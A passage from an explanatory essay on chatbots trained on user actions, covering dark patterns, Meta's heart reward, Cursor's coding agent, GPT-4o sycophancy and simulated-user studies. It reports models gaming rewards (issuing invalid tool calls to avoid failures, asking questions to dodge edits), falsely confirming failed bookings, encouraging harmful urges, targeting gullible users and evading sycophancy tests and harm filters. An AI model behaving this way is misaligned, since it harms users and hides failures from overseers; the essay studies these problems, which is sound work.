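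The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said of each post whether they wanted to see others like it. That question is close to asking for approval, so the audit measures p directly, which the headline tests could not do.

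The algorithm's posts scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and among political posts they scored 0.18 lower. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts, and were more hostile, by 0.24, towards the political side the reader opposed. They made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier.

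The audit did not record how much participants engaged with the posts. But Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised tests, which found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with posts in date order. Together with the audit's results, this suggests that the ranking raised activity with almost no gain in approval, so most of the rise must have come from e and e0. For political posts, approval fell, as it can when the most provocative posts are among the least liked. A hostile post can draw replies from people who object to it. Conversely, Dai and colleagues point out that educational content may be valuable to users yet get no response from them.

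These numbers may not hold for ordinary Twitter use. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they had to stop and consider about 20 posts in a row, where a normal user scrolls past many of them. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so even their date-ordered posts partly reflect what it showed them earlier.

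Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's 20 or so posts by that person's own answers. This version contained less anger and less hostility overall, but it mostly removed hostility toward the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may sincerely approve of such attacks, in which case a ranking based on approval would still show them.

### Dark patterns

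*Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding the button that declines an offer. They give the clearest evidence about e0 because they act at the moment of choice.

For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered people a subscription to an identity-theft protection service. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes the experiment. One group saw no dark patterns, a second saw mild ones and a third saw aggressive ones. The service was fake, but participants believed their own money was at stake until the researchers told them otherwise at the end. Mild dark patterns doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones roughly quadrupled it.

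The offer was the same in all three groups, so about the same share of each group should have wanted it. A seller who measured demand by sign-ups would instead conclude that the aggressive dark patterns had made the service four times as popular. Suppose the plain offer already signed up nearly everyone who wanted the service, which is plausible when accepting takes a click or two. Then e was already close to 1, and the additional sign-ups had to come from an increase in e0. On that assumption, at least half of the people who accepted under the mild dark patterns did not want the service, and neither did about three-quarters of those who accepted under the aggressive ones.

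That calculation relies on a guess about what people wanted. In a later experiment, *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and two computer scientists removed most of the guesswork by telling some participants what to want. They built a realistic imitation of a video-streaming site and asked more than 1,700 people, demographically matched to the US adult population, to sign up and make six privacy choices, such as whether to allow cookies or personalised advertisements. They told half to choose as they normally would and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible.

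For someone with those instructions, agreeing to share data is by definition an action without approval. So p is zero for that choice, and the rate of agreement equals e0, apart from participants who misunderstood or ignored the task. Some versions of the site repeatedly asked people to reconsider a private setting. Others made key information hard to see, preselected the less private option or required extra clicks to refuse. Several of these designs led people to share more data, including people whose only goal was to avoid sharing it. The effect appeared across all income, age and education levels.

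Outside the laboratory, a subscription can become a recorded action in the same way. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. A legal settlement has no comparison group, so we can't use it to estimate e0, but it shows that a company can collect such sign-ups on a commercial scale for years.

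Chatbots can apply pressure through conversation alone. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how six companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or partner, respond when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user and, after four replies from the chatbot, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and coders sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, while others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

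A developer who counts messages would record any answer to these as a success. But the user has said they want to stop, so an answer given out of guilt or politeness is weak evidence that they approve of what the chatbot wrote. The tactic targets e0. The audit shows that companion apps in real use produce such responses. It can't measure their effect, because the user was played by a language model that had no real reason to leave. It also doesn't show where the behaviour came from, which could be training on user actions, instructions from the developer or imitation of clingy characters in fiction.

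### When people catch on

Clickbait may become less effective over time. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click rates fell steeply over time. A story published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click. Offsetting that drop would have required adding about 14 negative words to a 15-word headline. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers. Upworthy likewise says that the "curiosity gap" headline lost its novelty and fell out of favour around 2014, after outlets of all kinds had copied it.

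Upworthy did not assign publication dates at random, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in click rate, such as Facebook's decision to demote stories that people quickly left. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines*, Upworthy's business collapsed after that decision. But the demotion would mainly have reduced the number of people who reached the site, and the click rate is the share of people who clicked after seeing a headline there. The demotion could lower that share only by changing who visited. Readers tiring of the style is a simpler explanation for the lower click rate, though Facebook's change better explains the collapse of the business.

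People were slower to adapt in other settings. Twitter's users spent more time with the engagement ranking even though they barely preferred its posts. In the streaming experiment, many people failed to resist dark patterns even when that was their assigned task, though a substantial minority got past them and stopped the site from selling their data. The difference may be due to how easily people can notice that they are being manipulated. Readers can learn to recognise clickbait after enough disappointing articles, but someone who overlooks a preselected box may never find out that they missed it.

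When people do learn, they learn to resist a particular style, and a new one can replace it. Strahilevitz is studying whether California's privacy rules have made dark patterns less common. The Law School reports that the rules are working, but that companies are using gaps in them and inventing patterns regulators did not foresee. A developer who keeps retraining a policy on new clicks could see the same turnover without anyone planning it. As users tire of one kind of provocation, it earns less reward, and training shifts the policy towards whatever still gets clicks.

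### From designed outputs to learned ones

This evidence shows that packaging can change e and e0 by tens of per cent for headlines and several-fold for dark patterns. It is weaker evidence about what a language model trained on user actions would learn, because nearly all of these outputs were designed by people who understood their audience. In training, a provocative output has to occur before a reward can reinforce it.

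Upworthy's procedure did contain half of that process. Editors wrote the candidate headlines, but clicks determined which one was used, much as reward determines which of a policy's outputs are reinforced. A language model can easily write 1,000 headlines for every story, which no editor can do. To estimate the effect of having more candidates, suppose that the headlines an editor might write for a story differ in log e with a standard deviation of 0.2, that e0 moves in proportion, and that the test has no noise. The best of four headlines will then typically get about 23% more clicks than the average one, the best of 25 about 48% more, and the best of 1,000 about 91% more. The model has presumably also been trained on a lot of clickbait, so it is unlikely to need luck to produce its first example. Some of ChatGPT's replies have ended by hinting at one more surprising tip, which uses the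 same information gap as an Upworthy headline.

Other parts of the evidence transfer less well. A chatbot can nag, flatter or tease in text, but it can't use some of the strongest dark patterns, such as shrinking a button or preselecting a box, unless it also controls the interface. Twitter's algorithm is the best precedent here because it learned from actions and nobody programmed it to favour anger, but it could only choose among posts that people had already written.

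Upworthy also depended on Facebook for its readers. Facebook could see what people did after they clicked, and had its own reasons to keep them from being disappointed. When a developer trains a chatbot on its own users' clicks, no intermediary like Facebook separately measures whether users regret clicking. The developer would have to measure regret itself and be willing to act on the results when they conflicted with the click count.

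## What have deployed language models learned from user actions?

The most detailed public account of training a chatbot on user actions comes from Meta. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much hearts counted towards the reward, then gave each version to real users. Accounts from the coding company Cursor and from OpenAI contain fewer measurements and leave more room for dispute about causes.

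### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a reply. Han and colleagues preferred this action to the thumbs-up partly because it better predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. The association held after they controlled for how much people initially used the chatbot. But satisfied users may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so the association doesn't show that getting more hearts would make users stay.

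Training used three reward models. One predicted hearts, one predicted which replies annotators would find more helpful, and one penalised unsafe replies. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a warm but useless reply to a prompt from the hearts set lost no reward directly, though the usual penalty for drift still applied.

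Han and colleagues then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
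| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The aggressive version's gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's interval runs from under 1% to 19%, so its true gain could be tiny. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, but one person may send dozens of messages and tap hearts out of habit.

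The helpfulness score fell by 4 to 5% in the moderate version and by 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model and its zero point is arbitrary. In the standard form of such a model, the difference between two scores determines the odds that annotators would prefer one reply to the other. On that scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means annotators would pick the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, a real but moderate loss.

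The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users tapped hearts in live tests. It predicted a rise of about 33% for the aggressive version, and the actual rise was 28%. Users did tap more hearts, so the aggressive version did not get its high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

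### How many hearts came from the goodbyes?

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because users often tapped one as they left. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. One user typed gibberish several times in a row and got a cheerful goodbye each time. Han and colleagues saw such repetition only in the aggressive version and recorded no visible reward hacking in the moderate one. But the moderate version's goodbyes had nearly tripled, and in one comparison with the baseline, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

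These farewells are the best-known result of the experiment, but they can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. Out of a million replies, the baseline wrote "bye" in 7,200 and the aggressive version in 28,000, which is 20,800 more. If a reply with "bye" keeps its twofold heart rate, it gets a heart 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%. The extra goodbyes then bring in

20,800 × 0.001 ≈ 21 hearts

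out of the 280 that the aggressive version gained. That is about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The same sum for the moderate version gives 13 of its 97 extra hearts. To account for all 280, the added goodbyes would have needed a heart rate of about 1.45%, more than 14 times the average.

Even 21 may be too many, because the twofold rate comes from conversations in which a goodbye was usually welcome. Someone who gets one in answer to a greeting is less likely to reward it. But counting the word "bye" misses other ways to end a conversation, such as wishing the user a wonderful day. Replies from both versions trained on hearts ended with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's, and Han and colleagues describe a general tendency to close the conversation. A reply that ends with good wishes instead of a question leaves the user little to do except tap a heart or leave, so this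 tendency could have produced many more hearts than the word "bye" did.

The chatbot could also have raised its rate of hearts per message without receiving more hearts, by ending conversations sooner. Suppose 100 conversations contain ten replies each and one conversation ends with a heart, giving one heart per 1,000 replies. If conversations shrink to eight replies, the same heart is now one in 800, and the rate has risen by 25%. Han and colleagues report hearts per message, not per conversation or per user, so their figures can't exclude this. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains more generally that what users write next depends on what the model has written, so a model can improve its average score by changing which prompts it receives. Random assignment makes the users of the three versions comparable, but it doesn't make the messages they later send comparable.

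### Warmth and the remaining hearts

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier also rated them as more positive. Their length changed by only 1% in the moderate version and 2% in the aggressive one, so users weren't just rewarding longer answers. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm tone matters most.

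People may have liked the warmer replies better, or they may have sent a heart only to return the warmth. Nobody asked the users what they thought of the replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the 28% came from approval and how much from the propensity to act.

Ignoring hearts from users who disapproved, approval alone could explain the 28% rise only if the share of replies users approved of also rose by 28%, for example from 60% to 77%, or from 70% to 90%. If users already approved of more than 78% of the baseline's replies, even universal approval could not have produced the whole gain. Such large increases also seem unlikely for replies that scored lower on helpfulness, but that score reflects annotators' choices, and the people chatting may have wanted company more than help.

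A developer could have learned more by occasionally asking users of each version whether the last reply was good. Retention data would also have helped. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they correlated with retention, but they don't report whether users of the aggressive version stayed longer.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the behaviour of the programmers who use it. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours, in which the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the result. They say the company uses real programmers because model developers can simulate a computer much more accurately than they can simulate the person giving it instructions.

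Composer works by issuing *tool calls*, such as commands to read a file or run a program. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Training can't directly reinforce discarded examples. A likely explanation is that training made ordinary failed attempts less probable, which made invalid calls more probable because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

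Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, so it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a bad choice, however often Composer did it. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate would otherwise have fallen steeply.

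Both behaviours kept unfavourable evidence out of the data, whereas Meta's chatbot provoked favourable actions with its goodbyes. Either approach raises the average score, but a developer has to look for different symptoms. Provoked actions show up as an unusual number of hearts or copies, while suppressed actions show up as missing data, such as tasks with no valid result or requests with no edit.

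Jackson and colleagues also report gains. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to judge it, so persistence is closer to approval than a click is. But an agent can also raise persistence by avoiding hard edits. Suppose programmers make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones, or 74% overall. If the agent asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard requests, it makes 80 edits and they keep 64 of them, or 80%, although no edit is any better. Cursor removed the incentive for this behaviour, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the A/B tests came before or after that fix.

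Dissatisfaction can also fall for reasons outside the model. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test on a tool that suggests code as programmers type. The team kept the same model and only stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that the programmer had ignored. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%, seven times the size of Cursor's drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Programmers presumably liked seeing fewer repeats, so the change was useful, but a team that judged the model by dismissals would have wrongly credited it with the improvement. Microsoft trained that model on grades from another language model, not on dismissals.

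Cursor argues that training on real users makes reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real programmers need to get work done and won't tolerate an agent that avoids it, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for hacks that annoy people. But Composer's reward, which came from users' responses, did not by itself stop it from avoiding edits. Cursor noticed the problem because it was also monitoring the editing rate. The argument is weaker still for hacks that users don't mind, such as a friendlier sign-off or an answer that is easier to copy, because users have no reason to report them.

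### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users to an absurd degree. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a roughly 24-hour rollback to an earlier version the next day.

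The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, part of a team that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report more firmly that staff who examined the update found that its training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

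All of these explanations come from inside OpenAI, which has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on X that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. The thumbs reward in the April update can't explain the flattery in March, although OpenAI's shorter statement suggests that it had used thumbs in training more generally.

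We can be more confident that the standing instructions were not to blame. Some people suspected a line telling the model to match the user's vibe. Willison (2025), a programmer who compared the instructions before and after the change, notes that OpenAI later ruled this out and called the new instructions a stopgap while it replaced the model.

The update also shows how user actions can influence a release. OpenAI had narrowed its candidates to a handful and tried them on small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user, but the company relied on the test results and released it. The forum post *A/B testing could lead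 LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this practice to a step of reinforcement learning, because the developer changes the model, checks whether users come back more often, and keeps the change only if they do. Choosing among a few candidates affects a model much less than thousands of training updates do, but it can still favour a model that provokes actions, even when no user action enters the training reward.

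Judging by what employees reported, HH probably earned more approval and not only more actions, at least at first. OpenAI's live tests can include side-by-side comparisons, in which users have to choose the better of two replies. If that is how OpenAI learned that users preferred HH, their propensity to act had little effect on the result, because they couldn't decline to react. The episode would then be mainly a case of sycophancy. Flattered users may also have tapped the thumbs-up more readily, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show this.

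The public reaction within days of the release seems to contradict the tests, but the users who complained were the most vocal and may not have been typical. People may also enjoy a compliment the first time and tire of it by the tenth, which a short test would miss. This disagreement is a reason to use the word "approval" carefully, since a user's opinion of one reply can differ from their opinion of the chatbot after a week.

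### ChatGPT's teaser endings

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users began to share replies that ended like clickbait. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected several from Reddit. An answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy layered hairstyle, closed by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make that could ruin it. Another offered to reveal a life-changing three-minute hack. Some users complained that when they asked for the promised information, it never came or didn't exist.

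Ending answers with a hook is close to what one would expect ChatGPT to learn if OpenAI had trained it on whether users send another message. The hook gives the user a reason to reply without improving the answer, and may make the answer worse by leaving out the useful part. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal October 2025 memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. MediaCat UK considered two explanations. OpenAI might have added the hooks to suit a new model designed for longer conversations, or the habit might have grown because people in tests asked more questions when they saw hooks. OpenAI didn't respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

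On 16 March, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, the everyday version of ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". The examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The note confirms that the phrasing was common enough to need fixing but does not explain what caused it.

A small experiment counts against training as the cause. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* tested models without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The question "How can I rake my yard?" had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but without a system prompt it produced none in 450 runs across the GPT-5 family. Another 864 runs, with varied questions and eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also produced none. A language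 model grader flagged three answers, which the researcher reclassified after checking them by hand. If the 450 runs were independent, the true rate without a system prompt is very probably below 0.7%.

The timing also suggests that the teasers came from the models' instructions rather than their training. The teasers seem to have appeared on several ChatGPT models at about the same time, and the researcher could still produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can change the instructions for all its models in an afternoon, while several models are unlikely to develop the same behavior in separate training runs on the same day and then lose it at the same time. The researcher admits that the dates are a guess based on when people started posting about the problem.

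This makes a change of instructions the better explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out training, because it removed the system prompt and never compared an old prompt with a new one. If OpenAI had trained a model on real ChatGPT conversations, all of which began with ChatGPT's system prompt, the model could have learned to write teasers only when it sees that prompt. A test without the prompt would then find no teasers. The researcher allows for the weaker possibility that training left some tendency that a new instruction happened to bring out.

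Two details in OpenAI's own publications also fit this account less well. The release notes label a January 2026 change as a system prompt update, but describe the March change only as an update to GPT-5.3 Instant. Milder hooks also appeared before the complaints. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement of 3 March, includes a sample answer about baseball from the older GPT-5.2 Instant that ends by offering to explain whether a signing helps competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". The newer model's answer ends by offering to explain why the off-season felt quiet, which it describes as an interesting signal about the sport's next phase.

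The experiment also recorded ordinary offers of further help, and these did occur without a system prompt. GPT-5.3 made one in 19% of its answers and GPT-5.4 mini in 71%, compared with about 6% for Google's two models and 16 to 18% for Anthropic's three. Offering to draw up a mowing schedule after answering a question about raking isn't bait, because it withholds nothing from the answer. But it makes a reply more likely, and a small change would turn it into a teaser. These rates suggest that training taught some models to offer more help, but they don't show whether the reward for it came from users, annotators or another model.

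OpenAI could settle the matter by running the same model with the system prompts from before, during and after the episode, and checking whether user actions influenced which prompts it chose. No public evidence shows that the company picked a prompt because it kept people talking in an A/B test, but if it did, user actions would have produced the teasers without any training.

Another of ChatGPT's habits in 2026, repeatedly mentioning goblins, shows why it is risky to assume that user actions explain every odd phrase. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI investigated and found a connection to an optional "nerdy" personality it had offered users. Without that investigation, someone could easily have argued that the goblins had spread because users found them charming and responded to them.

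### Notifications and companions

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou had a good reason to train a language model on clicks but decided against it. Its app sends notifications inviting people to watch a video, and *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model writes them. The company showed small groups of users different notifications for the same video and trained a reward model to predict which would get more clicks. As in Upworthy's headline tests, the content behind the click stayed the same.

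Bie and colleagues explored using this reward model for reinforcement learning, but found that clicks depended heavily on conspicuous details such as the names of pop idols and specific numbers. A policy trained to get more clicks could learn to put such details into notifications whether or not they appeared in the video, which would raise e0 by drawing clicks to videos with no idol in them. Bie and colleagues report no measurements of this happening, so the concern is a judgement by engineers who know the data, not an experimental result.

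They instead trained the model to imitate good past notifications, had it write several candidates in different styles, and used the reward model only to pick one. The past notifications needed a click rate above 0.6%, with at least half of the viewers watching for a long time and fewer than 1% reacting with dislike. The last two conditions kept out some of the most misleading examples. Clicks on the replaced notifications still rose by 14%, while the number of people using the app each day rose by 0.067%. Picking the best of a few candidates also selects for clicks, so some of the gain could come from more enticing wording. But this method can only choose among notifications that the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning could keep changing the model to write new ones.

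Other companies accept engagement as the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes conversational models in production whose developers test every update on live users. They judge success mainly by the share of users who engage at all and how much the engaged users do. The second measure can mislead because it leaves out everyone who has stopped engaging. If half of the engaged users send 2 messages a day and half send 20, the average is 11. An update that drives away the lighter users raises the average to 20, even though nobody sends more messages. The share of users who engage would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

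The developers of Ash, an emotional support chatbot, try to make users more likely to return, but only within limits. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training on predictions of return together with signals about the user's welfare, which are meant to constrain how the chatbot brings people back. In the offline experiments, the researchers replayed 1,500 openings of real conversations, generated several possible replies at each turn and kept the one that a trained model scored highest. They then used another model to estimate from the finished conversation how likely the user was to return. People return to a supportive chatbot because it helped them, but also because they are still unhappy or have begun to depend on it, so the safeguard depends on how well the welfare signals distinguish these users.

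## What happens when models are trained on simulated users?

Outsiders can't rerun a commercial chatbot's training, so they can rarely be sure which part of it caused a behaviour. Researchers who simulate the users can choose the reward, decide what each user wants, and repeat the training with one thing changed. The drawback is that the users are only programs, often language models prompted to play a certain kind of person.

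### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed four kinds of conversation in which they expected a chatbot to earn higher ratings by behaving badly. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Setting | The user's situation | What pleases the user | Rating before training | Rating after |
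|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encouragement | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | Hearing that the booking worked | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Doing it, because it always turns out to feel good | 8.4 | 9.5 |
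| Politics | Asks a loaded question | Agreement | 6.8 | 9.6 |

A second language model took the user's point of view and scored each reply. Williams and colleagues wanted to imitate real users, who only occasionally give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but language models were very bad at following instructions to react only sometimes. So the researchers ranked the conversations by score, treated the top sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, and left out the rest.

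The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely, without needing pairs of replies to the same message. The updated chatbot then talked to new users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. Another model had written about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice and had to learn general habits.

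The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training at first prevented nearly all of these behaviours, except for some bad advice in the third setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It confirmed a table at a restaurant whose reservation system was down, and it reassured a transplant patient who was considering skipping a dose of medication.

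The training included no examples of such replies, since the method explores only by sampling what the chatbot already writes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method is good at finding small changes to harmless replies that raise the rating. Training can therefore build up to a provocative reply gradually by reinforcing these changes.

The same problems developed in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some habits also carried over to new settings. A chatbot trained only on action advice also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the untrained model.

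### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who ask a therapy chatbot about their drinking don't want it to encourage them to drink, so another version of the therapy experiment used two kinds of user. In the overspending conversations, for example, the simulated rater was instructed to want either approval for overspending or advice against it. Users of the first kind are called "gameable". The chatbot also saw notes that described gameable users as easily convinced and the others as independent.

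Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the others sensible advice. In one comparison, a restaurant owner said he had shouted at his staff and his wife and needed help with his anger. The chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to yell more often when they described him as someone who considered the chatbot infallible.

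In the mixed population, the chatbot earned much higher ratings by targeting gameable users than it would have by encouraging everyone. A chatbot trained only on gameable users scored 8.6 with them but 1.4 with everyone else. The chatbot trained on the mixture raised its rating from 4.3 to 6.5 with gameable users and from 6.8 to 7.1 with the others.

Gameable users made up only 2% of all users, but they probably supplied far more than 2% of the training examples, which would help explain their influence. At the start, they rated the chatbot's sensible replies much lower than other users did, so their conversations would have tended to fall into the bottom sixteenth (6.25%), which supplied the thumbs-down examples. If all their conversations landed there, they would account for 2 / 6.25, or 32%, of those examples. Real ratings can be similarly skewed, since they also come mostly from the extremes.

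The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. Other versions had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely on how users answered it. It made more mistakes in these versions. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of its conversations with the others.

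### Why tests and filters missed the problem

Someone checking these chatbots with standard tests might have approved them. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to quiz questions, and the other measures how much a user's feelings about a piece of work change the model's feedback on it. The toxicity test measures the probability that the model produces at least one toxic completion when it continues a sentence 25 times. Higher scores are worse on all three.

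| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model. A quiz question contains no notes about a gullible user, so it gives the chatbot no cue to misbehave.

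The last row comes from an attempt to fix the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful urges. They did improve its test scores, so a developer relying on the tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

Another experiment used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. One version of the filter used a simple question about harm, another used a long list of principles, a third used a five-point harm scale, and a fourth turned the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-talk and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly mild, yet the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones.

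In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking. When a user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The filter model could see the failure and had instructions to treat hiding errors as deception, but it still let many such replies through.

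A filter for harm would be even less useful against the propensity channel. A warm goodbye or an easily copied summary isn't harmful, so the filter wouldn't remove it. Inspecting a chatbot's replies to the kinds of users it trained on is more promising, but normally only the developer has those conversations. GPT-4o-mini could recognise overt encouragement of drug use in them, though it often missed subtler nudging.

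### Winning customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models competed for an audience rather than for rating points. They wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or article.

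El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The table shows the results of a second method, in which the models also learned to predict what audience members thought of the messages. Win rates are against the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o flagged the problems.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
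|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misleading claims | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

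One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't give the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

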